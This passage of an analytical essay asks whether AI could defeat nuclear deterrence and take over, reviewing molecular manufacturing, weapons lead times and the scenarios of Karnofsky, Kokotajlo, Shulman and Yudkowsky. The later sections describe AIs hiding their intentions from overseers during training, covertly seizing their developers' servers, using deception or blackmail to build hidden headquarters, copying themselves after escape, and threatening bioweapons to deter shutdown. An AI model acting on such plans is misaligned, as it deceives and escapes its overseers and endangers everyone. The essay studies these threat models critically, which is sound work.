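Researchers have made some progress toward the fourth step. titotal describes a molecular arm, developed by a British team, that picks up, moves and releases another molecule when chemists change the acidity of the liquid. Another team used a small robot made of DNA to attack tumors in mice. Each device does one job, and neither can build a copy of itself.

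Critics once doubted that even a very capable AI could solve the protein folding problem, so AlphaFold counts in Yudkowsky's favor. But it also shows that folding was not the main obstacle to molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky imagined that an AI might have the technology about a week after solving folding, but people have had accurate structure predictions for almost six years and still don't have it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because AlphaFold does one task and he was writing about an AI that could also think about everything else. Still, most of the remaining work is building and testing.

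### Would a superintelligence make the difference?

Several readers complained that titotal had mostly answered the wrong question. Kokotajlo agreed in a reply that ordinary human research would probably not produce a nanofactory any time soon, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He guessed there was about an 80 percent chance that some diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible, and a 95 percent chance if it could be made of any material. He put the chance that some kind of powerful nanofactory would appear at about 50 percent, but the chance that it would be diamondoid at only 5 percent.

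titotal put the chance that a diamondoid factory is possible at 10 percent or less, but agreed that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is very probably possible. Both admitted that these were guesses. Their real disagreement was about what would slow a superintelligence down.

titotal thought it would be experiments. Good simulations of chemistry can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and they are only approximate, so an AI would have to test its designs. If it hired people to do this, it would have to work at their pace. If it wanted an automated laboratory, people would first have to build one, which would probably take years.

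Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences with an obedient country to work for them could build such a laboratory in a year or two. People would do the physical work, and the AIs would direct it. They could then carry out far more research than humans had done so far. titotal had assumed the AI would work in secret. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed this, and that secrecy would probably make the project significantly harder. titotal then objected that some people in the obedient country would warn the rest of the world, and Kokotajlo left that point for later.

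Giving up secrecy would make a nanofactory easier to build, but it would weaken the argument about nuclear weapons. In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios, secrecy keeps anyone from bombing the AI before it is ready. If a whole country worked openly on a nanofactory for several years, its rivals would know what to attack and have time to do it. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed also thought a sudden advance was extremely unlikely to surprise someone who followed the field closely, unless it came from a secret crash program.

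Some readers on LessWrong suggested other ways around the difficulty. One thought "diamondoid bacteria" should stand for any organism that combined biology with industrial materials, such as a cell that could use carbon nanotubes. Another wrote that highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone without any diamond. A third instead pointed out that an AI might need much better computers to design nanotechnology, and might need nanotechnology to build those computers.

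Readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also argued about what it would mean if the diamond route failed. Some thought it would hardly matter, because the route was only an example of what a superintelligence might do. Others replied that if someone keeps giving an example that turns out not to work, people should become at least a little less confident in the conclusion. The second view seems right, especially for nuclear arsenals, because engineered bacteria might be a good substitute for nanobots as a way to kill people but would not stop a missile from launching.

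### From a factory to a disarming strike

Even if a nanofactory worked as well as Drexler claimed, its owner would still have to find, reach and disable a nuclear power's weapons to disarm it. The feasibility studies do not cover how the owner would do this.

Submarines are a good test because Gubrud thought miniature sensors would eventually make it impossible for them to hide. If the top 400 meters of the world's oceans were divided into cubes 100 meters on a side, putting a sensor in each would take about 144 billion sensors. At one gram each, they would weigh about 144,000 metric tons. A one-kilogram factory that doubled every 10,000 seconds could reach that mass in just over three days, if it had enough energy and material.

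So a nanofactory could solve the problem of quantity. Each sensor could also carry a capable computer, since Drexler expected one as fast as a 1990s desktop to fit into a cube a thousandth of a millimeter wide. But each sensor would have to recognize a quiet submarine up to about 87 meters away, get enough power to work for months and avoid drifting off with the current. It would also have to report what it found, although radio hardly travels through seawater and other ships could hear a signal sent by sound. The attacker would then have to catch up with every submarine and disable its missiles at nearly the same time as the weapons on land. None of this is obviously impossible, but it depends on oceanography, acoustics and tactics as well as chemistry.

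Both sides in the debate over feasibility tended to assume the technology would have great military value. In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler wrote that failing to develop it would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament." Open Philanthropy thought it might disrupt deterrence between countries, and mentioned an arms race or an attack to stop a rival from getting the technology. It did not discuss how one country could destroy another's nuclear weapons. It guessed that the most worrying products would include centrifuges for enriching uranium, which nanofactories might make much easier to produce. In that case, molecular manufacturing could soon lead to more countries having nuclear weapons.

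## How fast a research lead becomes fielded weapons

Molecular manufacturing is only one technology that might defeat nuclear arsenals. Whatever a country's AI invented, the country would still have to turn it into equipment its forces could use before its rivals caught up or made their arsenals harder to attack.

### From idea to usable force

Six steps lie between an idea and a weapon that a commander can rely on, although they often overlap.

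| Step | What has to happen | What faster thinking can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers decide what to build and predict how it will behave | Nearly all of it |
| Experiment | Researchers find out facts that theory cannot supply | Choosing and analyzing experiments, but not waiting for them to run |
| Production | Factories make the materials, parts and finished weapons | Planning and, with good robots, much of the labor |
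| Testing | Crews try out complete weapons and engineers fix the faults | Finding the cause of a fault, and some tests if simulations are accurate |
| Deployment | Weapons reach their bases, ships or orbits | Scheduling, but not travel |
| Integration | Commanders link the weapon to sensors, communications and trained crews | Software and plans, but not people's practice |

The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that even an infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up a weapons program, because people could not run experiments fast enough to keep it busy. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a program's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

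1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a program would normally take ten years, three of them for design. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as people reduces those three years to about a day, but the program still takes seven years. If the AI's advice also halves the time for everything else, the program takes three and a half years. To finish in one year, the country would have to build, test and train about seven times as fast as normal.

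Shulman and Armstrong argued that a short lead in AI could become a long lead in weapons. But a six-month lead with research going a hundred times as fast is worth 50 years of ordinary progress only if every part of the research speeds up that much. Otherwise the leader might be 50 years ahead in designs and only a few years ahead in weapons.

### Lead times in the nuclear age

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about six years and seven months later. More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4 percent.

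The designers also had to wait for the plants to produce plutonium. In 1944 they tested the first plutonium made in a reactor and found that it gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple bomb they had planned, so they had to develop a much more complicated one. Physicists had worried about this, but they couldn't find out how serious the problem was until they had the material.

Germany started its own uranium research in 1939 but had given up on an industrial effort by 1942. The Soviet Union ran a small project during the war and began a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima. Secrecy kept Japan from preparing for the bomb, but Soviet spies still infiltrated the American project.

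The Soviet government ordered the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, in May 1954. It flew successfully in August 1957 but did not enter service until January 1960. The United States used that time to put bombers on alert, build warning radars in the Arctic and speed up its own missile program. When the R-7 was ready, the Soviet Union had only a handful of launch pads for it, and the first American intercontinental missiles were already in service.

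Missiles on submarines came sooner. A Soviet submarine launched a ballistic missile in September 1955, but it had to surface first, and the missile could fly only about 150 kilometers. The United States approved a much better system, Polaris, in December 1956. A submerged submarine fired a Polaris missile in July 1960, and the first patrol, with 16 missiles, began that November. The navy took less than four years partly because it already had nuclear-powered submarines and could lengthen one that was under construction. The Soviet Union took until 1967 to put a submarine with as many missiles into service. An AI that could improve equipment a country already had might save time in the same way.

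Missile defense has developed much more slowly. A Soviet interceptor destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead in a test in 1961. The United States completed a defensive site in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. In 1983, President Reagan began a far more ambitious program, which never produced a shield. Today, according to pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target.

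If the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. Each would have about a 4 percent chance of getting through, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently and the attacker uses no decoys.

Some of the delay was political, since a treaty limited such defenses from 1972 to 2002. But rivals also kept making the task harder by adding cheap decoys and putting several warheads on one missile.

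The builders of the atomic bomb had to understand uranium and plutonium, whose properties are fixed. A missile defense has to work against opponents who study it and adapt, and a disarming strike is more like missile defense than like the bomb. An attacker would therefore probably need longer than the bomb's lead time suggests.

### Would a small project be big enough?

In the 2014 discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, Paul Christiano estimated that a small AI project with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

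If the budget is for one year, such a team could do work that would normally cost 10 trillion dollars, which is only about an eighth of the nearly 80 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services the world economy produced in 2014. If the increase were 1,000-fold instead, the team could do a trillion dollars' worth of work, less than the roughly 1.8 trillion dollars the world's governments spent on their armed forces that year.

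The commenter diegocaleiro replied that a project could also grow by stealing. If it stole wealth faster than the world economy grew, it could eventually own most of what the world produced. Where a company's identity was stored as data, the project might in effect become the company by taking over its name, signature and bank accounts. It could also set its opponents against each other to keep them from acting together.

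At 3 percent growth, the project would have had to steal more than 2.4 trillion dollars a year, which its victims would notice. A more selective thief might need to take far less, because missile plans or a captured factory could be worth more to it than a trillion dollars in cash and could let it skip some of the six steps.

Christiano took more seriously the possibility that the value of different resources might suddenly change. If AI research became by far the most important thing in the world, he wrote, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. Its resources would have to become about 90,000 times as valuable relative to everyone else's. Christiano thought such a change would matter little if it came slowly but could be decisive if it came fast. He did not think a fast change was very likely, and he thought clearer communication could make it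 less likely.

His calculation treats productivity as a single number, which overstates what the project could build, because a team that became 10,000 times better at design would not automatically have 10,000 times as much steel or as many launch pads. Free design work would have cut the cost of the Manhattan Project by about 4 percent.

### A century of progress in a decade

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have tried to estimate how much AI could speed up technology in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, they point out, the time from the discovery of fission to the first atomic test would have been around 200 days. (A tenth of the real interval is closer to 240.)

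They use a standard economic model in which technology *A* grows at the rate

*αS*^*λ* *A*^−*β*,

where *S* is total research effort and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and *β* at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort would have to rise immediately by a factor of about 21.5 and then grow by 40 percent a year to maintain the pace. After a decade, it would be about 600 times what it was at the start.

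In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. That is far more than 600-fold, and in the model it produces over 300 years' worth of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs laboratories and experiments as well as thought, so they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still easily exceeds. They also argue that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. But they acknowledge in a note that the result depends on the model. If extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do in parallel, a ten-million-fold increase might make progress only about 13 times as fast as normal, even before ideas get harder to find. They write that the argument for a century of progress in a decade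 is then no longer clear.

Their century of progress is also an average over all fields. They say that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and other simulation-heavy fields could make up for no progress in medicine. A weapons program, however, can advance only as fast as its slowest essential part. A country could make a century of progress in software while its work on detecting submarines still depended on how quickly ships could put sensors in the ocean.

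Production might also speed up if robots could build more robots and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that new power plants and high-tech factories now take about one to three years to build, though Tesla finished a factory in Shanghai in ten months. In one of their examples, the stock of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years, so a thousandfold expansion takes 25 years. If it doubled every six months, the same expansion would take five years. They think growth could eventually be much faster, citing fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, but they do not claim to know how fast it would get.

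A country with this much industry could build the thousands of interceptors needed for a serious missile defense. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an effective one could let a nuclear power strike first without fear of retaliation, even if some enemy weapons survived the strike. They also think industrial growth could make nuclear arsenals far larger. If both sides had automated factories, a country's rival could respond to more interceptors by building more warheads.

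### Why adoption might be slower

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between better AI methods, products based on them, and the long process of people and organizations learning to use those products. Each stage can advance only so fast. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to learn to redesign buildings, production lines and working practices around it.

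Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two AI systems that learned from experience. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads can kill people and developers could expand their trials only gradually.

The comparison with electricity is less useful for weapons than for the economy. A government that wants one new weapon can put a single organization in charge and accept risks that a car company could not, as the United States did in the Second World War. It does not have to wait for millions of businesses to change how they work. The comparison with cars applies more directly, because a weapon, like a car, has to work reliably outside the laboratory.

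In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had that situation in mind, so the two sides disagree partly because they are describing different futures.

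*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how far AI advice helps with physical work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use the Internet and the leading AI chatbots, and the other half only the Internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

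The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues afterward combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

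Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the people with AI and 12 percent of the others to finish. The chatbots often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial tested novices and used models from mid-2025. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes and could direct skilled technicians or robots. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an AI that does very well on written tests will speed up laboratory work as much as its scores suggest.

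pimpale offers one of the few estimates for a disarming strike in particular. Once a country had a large enough lead in AI, pimpale thinks, it might need two to five years to develop and deploy the necessary weapons. This does not require superintelligence or a new scientific principle. In pimpale's scenario, set in the mid-2030s, AI makes known technologies such as satellites and interceptors cheap enough to build in very large numbers.

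pimpale also puts the current American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally capable AI long before the American weapons were ready. The lead would therefore have to grow, and pimpale expects that it might, because a country with better AI can use it to develop still better AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly argues that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. If the transition took months or years, Delaney thinks, China would probably have time to notice and respond.

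### An attack that nobody can rehearse

A disarming strike is especially hard to test. An attacker can test a missile on an empty range and practice finding its own submarines, but it cannot attack all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, see what went wrong and try again.

Even ordinary weapons can fail after too few realistic tests. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which tended to run too deep and had unreliable detonators. The navy had done little live testing before the war, partly because torpedoes were expensive, and did not fix all the main faults until late 1943. It was able to fix them because crews returned and reported the problems. An attacker that discovered a similar fault during a disarming strike might lose several cities in retaliation before it could fix it.

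The reliability an attacker needs is also very hard to demonstrate. In the earlier illustration with 200 weapons, an attacker who wanted to be almost certain of success could tolerate only about one failure in 20,000. The attacker would need about 60,000 trials in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, and no country has tested a missile anywhere near that often.

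Simulation might provide the missing practice. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, and relies on computer models and smaller experiments to judge whether its warheads would still work. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been fully tested, because its designers were confident that such a simple device would work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make simulations useful in many more fields. An AI could simulate millions of attacks, varying the weather and the defender's decisions, to look for a plan that succeeded in nearly all of them.

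The attacker could also check parts of its model against reality, for example by seeing whether a submarine it believed it had been tracking returned to port when and where the model predicted. After hundreds of correct predictions, the attacker would have good reason to trust its tracking in peacetime.

But the American warhead models are based on more than a thousand real nuclear tests, while nobody has data from a real disarming strike. If a simulation is wrong about how a submarine crew would react to losing contact with its commanders, running it another million times will repeat the mistake without providing the evidence that a million independent trials would.

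Narayanan and Kapoor describe a medical example of this problem. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed highly accurate in the company's own checks. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool's predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected sepsis. A system that tracked submarines could have a similar flaw if it relied on peacetime routines that crews would abandon in a crisis.

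More advanced weapons do not necessarily remove the difficulty. Delaney considers tiny drones that would block missile launchers by setting off small explosions, and thinks they would probably miss some weapons, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. Delaney's estimate is a judgment without a calculation behind it, but an attacker would need strong evidence to be confident that it was wrong.

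A country could instead reveal its new weapons and hope that its rivals would give in without a fight. pimpale thinks this could avoid a war and would be less vulnerable to spies than a secret plan. The country could then test its sensors and interceptors openly and get better evidence that they worked. But its rivals could study the same tests and use the time to build decoys, hide more weapons or keep more submarines at sea. pimpale expects an attacker with better AI to answer these countermeasures faster than the defender could produce them. The history of missile defense suggests that staying ahead of countermeasures would be difficult, although no country has yet tried it with such a large research lead.

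## Arguments that AI could prevail without new technology

If new weapons take years to build and nobody can rehearse their use, an AI seeking power might do better with tools that already exist. In 2014, Bostrom listed hijacking political processes and using existing weapons among an AI's options. From about 2020, several writers centered their arguments on such tools, partly to reach readers who doubted molecular manufacturing or superintelligence.

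### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He summarized Bostrom's case about superpowers and advanced weapons, called it the standard argument, and wrote that the danger did not depend on it. He assumed AI systems only about as capable as people, each able to do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He also assumed that these systems would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and left why they would want to for later posts.

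Karnofsky based his estimate of their numbers on how much more computing power it takes to develop an AI than to run it. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, choosing assumptions consistent with such an AI arriving around 2036. Training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each.

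That would be over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that can run for a year is the total computation used in training divided by the computation one copy uses in a year, so it varies greatly with the assumptions.

| Operations for training | Operations per second for each copy | Copies that could run for a year |
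|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 317,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 |

Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, although he noted that using its central assumptions throughout would have given him more copies. If human-level AI took much less computing power to train, the first population might be the size of a large company. Karnofsky would reply that the population could grow, because the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. If their number doubled every three months, 32,000 copies would become 317 million in a little over three years, so the starting number mostly affects how much time people would have to notice.

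### From copies to an army

Karnofsky thought the copies might soon have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. But they would still be seriously vulnerable, because most of their servers would be in a few places that people could attack or switch off if they realized what was happening.

The AIs would need what Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters," property where they could safely run servers, do research and build military equipment. They might get people to rent it for them through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. Because the property would belong to humans on paper, the authorities would have trouble spotting it. Alternatively, the AIs might take over the servers of the company that runs them while appearing to do their jobs. In the meantime most of them would behave well, just as people who hope for a revolution usually avoid small, doomed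 uprisings.

From the headquarters, the AIs would buy more property and build more factories and robots until they could defeat everyone else. Karnofsky suggested that they might produce overwhelming amounts of military equipment, break into enough computers to disable or control other people's equipment, or develop extremely powerful weapons such as bioweapons. His argument did not require new weapons, since they were only one of these options.

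He also thought that deliberately running very few human-level AIs might be no safer, because a single AI that escaped could hack into servers, copy itself and find plenty of computing power that no other AI was using.

Karnofsky does not mention nuclear weapons in the essay. He comes closest when he remarks that the headquarters could acquire enough destructive power and human allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. This is a reasonable account of how the AIs might become safe from attack, but it does not explain how they would then defeat countries that are safe for the same reason.

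Karnofsky answered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI by arguing that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. North Korea holds out against far richer rivals, which casts doubt on this as a general rule, especially since Karnofsky's AIs might have an economy only about as large as humanity's. The AIs would probably need to get inside the computers and organizations that control nuclear weapons to overcome the states that have them. This might be easier for them than for a foreign state because, under Karnofsky's assumptions, the AIs that governments used for defense would side with the attacking AIs.

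### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs win largely because there are so many of them. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small force with slightly better technology can sometimes conquer a large part of the world.

He gave three examples from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and conquered the Aztec empire of several million people in a little over two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

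Kokotajlo thought technology explained only part of this. The conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributed to their countries' long experience with unfamiliar peoples. He concluded that an AI would not need anything like self-replicating nanobots. Better software for drones, missile defense, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough, and the AI might succeed "without any new physical technologies at all."

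Kokotajlo thought he had probably got the basic idea for his essay from a comment Joshua Fox made in a 2014 discussion that KatjaGrace hosted. Other participants had immediately replied that European diseases helped the Spanish and that many local rebels joined them. Readers of the essay raised both points again.

Matthew Barnett argued at length for the role of disease. He quoted estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years, and pointed out that the epidemic had killed the emperor and started a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that even an empire with a tenth of its population would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage.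 Barnett thought this answer focused too much on the number of survivors, because a state that loses most of its people and leaders may stop working as a state.

Kokotajlo briefly qualified his claim with "in times of chaos & disruption, at least," but withdrew the qualification after reading three histories of the conquests. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from disease. However, Barnett noted that Afonso mostly took trading ports rather than conquering whole civilizations. Afonso is therefore also the example least like a world takeover.

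Kokotajlo accepted the point about local allies and used it in his argument. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, about a thousand Spaniards fought alongside at least 80,000 local warriors. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. An AI might similarly advise one side in a war between humans and end up in charge afterward.

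This is a good reason not to picture AI takeover as robots fighting all of humanity. But the essay does not mention nuclear weapons, and its examples include nothing comparable. The Aztecs could kill Spaniards in Mexico but could not harm Spain. If an AI won over one nuclear power and used it against the others, they could still destroy that country's cities.

Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor may be the most useful part of the comparison. He seized the emperor at their first meeting, and the troops nearby backed away, probably in part because they feared for the emperor's life. An AI that could blackmail or deceive a president might likewise prevent an order to retaliate without disabling any missiles. But it would have to do this in every hostile nuclear state, and governments have planned for the loss of their leaders through arrangements such as Britain's sealed instructions.

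### Shulman on retaliation

Carl Shulman addressed nuclear weapons more directly in a two-part interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released in 2023. When Patel asked about Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in the first part, Shulman guessed that technology would eventually surpass biology in some important ways. He preferred not to rely on this, since he could reach many of the same conclusions from more widely accepted ideas. In the second part, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he said he had emphasized methods that need less innovation because he thought public discussion had neglected them.

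In Shulman's central scenario, AI systems secretly gain control of the computers that people use to train and monitor them, while everything appears to go well. Countries that distrust one another use the AIs to build automated industries and then automated armies, which could grow very quickly because robots would help make more robots. The takeover might begin when a government gives its army an order and the army does not obey. The AIs would not have to invent a weapon or smuggle in a factory, because people would already have built the industries and armies they needed.

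This is perhaps the strongest scenario without exotic weapons. But it may not eliminate the nuclear deterrent if human crews look after the missiles and submarines, since they might obey their government even when the robots did not.

Shulman also considered AIs that had to act before people had built many robots. He thought bioweapons would suit them because these need much less equipment than nuclear weapons. An AI that could kill most people would be in a position like a nuclear superpower's, he said, and a government might not dare to destroy its servers. Patel objected that governments would surely rather lose most of their people than lose all power to an AI. Shulman replied that the governments would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true.

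An engineered disease would be a new weapon, but it would serve a different purpose from the nanobots of earlier scenarios. It would only have to make people afraid to use their weapons, not find or disable submarines. Shulman acknowledged that this would not be enough on its own to take over the world, but it would let the AI hold off attacks while it built robots that could survive without people.

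The AI might also offer its services to countries that were behind in the AI race. Shulman suggested that it could make better use of sensor data, perhaps finding hidden submarines and missiles on trucks so that its allies could strike them first. Lieber and Press, and later Dafoe, described the same danger, and there is the same uncertainty about whether the attacker has found every weapon. When Patel asked how likely a forcible AI takeover was by any route, Shulman said one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

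### Why an arsenal might not deter an AI

Shulman's most important claim about nuclear weapons is that mutually assured destruction "may have much less deterrent value on rogue AI." Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so he thought its goals probably would not depend much on the survival of any one copy. If some copies and enough equipment to rebuild survived, the AI could start a nuclear war itself.

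A reader of the blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argued that people would regard losing 99 percent of their country as the end of it, but that an AI might accept the same loss if its enemies were gone and the remaining 1 percent could rebuild.

Rebuilding is the difficult part. A hard disk in a cave can preserve an AI, but the AI can't act until someone or something runs it. Shulman pointed out that computer chips depend on huge supply chains, and that the surviving equipment would have to make more parts than it lost to wear. A hidden site that lost 20 percent of its equipment each year and could replace only half of that loss would shrink by half in less than seven years. A site that doubled its equipment every year would grow a hundredfold in about the same time. Whether retaliation would deter the AI could depend on which kind of site it had.

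Shulman said that with current technology, the equipment for such rebuilding would have to be very large. A smaller version would need more advanced technology, perhaps a very flexible 3D printer. The argument would then depend partly on invention again, which he was trying to avoid. An AI that used only existing technology would have to fear nuclear war for much the same reason as people do, because the war would destroy the power stations, factories and workers it needed.

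An AI might also be hard to find. Nobody can threaten to bomb a computer whose location is unknown, and Karnofsky suggested that AIs could split up among many headquarters or hide on servers used for other purposes. Early on, though, a very capable AI might be too large to hide easily. In the interview, Shulman gave the example of an 80-terabyte AI, which would need a thousand 80-gigabyte chips to run even one copy. Such chips are usually in large data centers that are easy to identify. Later, the AI might make smaller versions of itself for particular jobs, so the defenders' best chance would come at the beginning. Shulman thought this was a reason to expect the AI to hide its intentions at first.

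Even if a government found the computers, they might be in its own cities. It would be absurd for the United States to threaten to drop a hydrogen bomb on Virginia, but a government that controls the territory can cut off the electricity or send soldiers into the building instead. The AI is therefore no safer from being shut down, even though nuclear weapons are useless against it there. The case is harder if the computers are in another nuclear-armed country that cannot or will not switch them off, because bombing them would mean attacking that country.

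Finally, people might not know who was responsible. An AI could act through hired criminals or pretend to be a foreign government, and a country that retaliated quickly might hit the wrong target.

Uncertainty about who is responsible would best protect an AI while it was stealing money or preparing in secret. It would protect the AI less once it tried to govern the world, because it would have to start giving orders, and people would then know who they were fighting.

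### When a state owns the AI

These reasons apply much less to a government that uses an AI it controls. The location of its capital is known, and restoring a backup of the AI would not bring back the people killed there. In reply to the reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* about 99 percent losses, its author agreed that those who value what they already have are easier to threaten. A democratic United States, for example, would not try to overpower China unless it was almost certain to avoid a catastrophic response.

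The same writer worried that this could change once machines did most of the work. A government would then no longer need its civilians for production, and leaders with secure shelters might take greater risks with everyone else's lives.

A state might also try to win without giving its rival a good reason to fire. The post describes a country with a large economic and military lead that demands one concession at a time, each too small to justify nuclear war, while using propaganda to persuade the other side that resistance is hopeless. This needs no new weapon and leaves the rival's arsenal intact. It is dangerous because nobody can be sure which demand will provoke retaliation, and a leader might tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something minor.

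### The burdens of using existing tools

An argument that does not rely on new weapons is less vulnerable if predicted technologies never arrive. Karnofsky's reasoning, for example, is unaffected if no one ever builds a nanofactory. This kind of argument also easily covers disasters short of takeover, which Sotala had in mind when he proposed the lower threshold of "major" strategic advantage.

Without new technology, the AIs need more time and more help. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one AI has to stay hidden for about a week while a few people run errands for it. In Karnofsky's, a vast number of AIs might have to conceal their intentions for years while they earn money, acquire property and recruit people who could later back out. Shulman stressed how hard this could be. AIs in training would have to keep giving the answers their overseers rated highest, including plans for stopping an AI rebellion.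 He said that no human coup or conspiracy had ever faced that level of difficulty. If researchers learned to read an AI's intentions from its internal workings, one failure to hide them could expose the whole plan.

The AIs would also have to cooperate with one another. Bostrom avoided this problem by imagining a single AI with one set of goals, but Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate. If some of them told people about the plan or preferred the current arrangement, the number of AIs relative to humans would matter much less.

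Even if AIs cooperated and set up the kind of headquarters Karnofsky describes, they would have to keep their property, power supply and human helpers after governments started looking for them. They would then have to find a way to overcome states that could still use nuclear weapons.

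## Writers who kept or softened the novel-weapon assumption, 2020 to 2026

Karnofsky and Shulman argued that AI could take over without inventing anything. Other writers still based their arguments on new weapons, but most replaced nanofactories with sensors, drones and missile defenses. Several also said explicitly that these weapons would have to defeat nuclear retaliation, a step that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had left out.

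### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky's position changed little. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, repeats the mail-order route to a nanofactory from his 2008 chapter. The scenario ends with the diamondoid machines, hidden in people's blood, that titotal later examined.

Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model" because he thinks a superintelligence would do at least as well. He still relies on engineering calculations about machines that nobody has built.

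If the machines did work, they would be more effective against submarines than the gas attack in Bostrom's story, which sealed crews might survive. If the AI waited a few months after its machines had spread, longer than a missile submarine usually stays on patrol, nearly every sailor at sea would have come aboard already carrying them. According to pimpale, even Perimeter only passed launch authority to people in a bunker, so it would also need someone alive. Retaliation would fail because nobody would be left to order it or carry it out. Unless the machines could tell people apart, though, this would be little use to a government that wanted its own citizens to survive.

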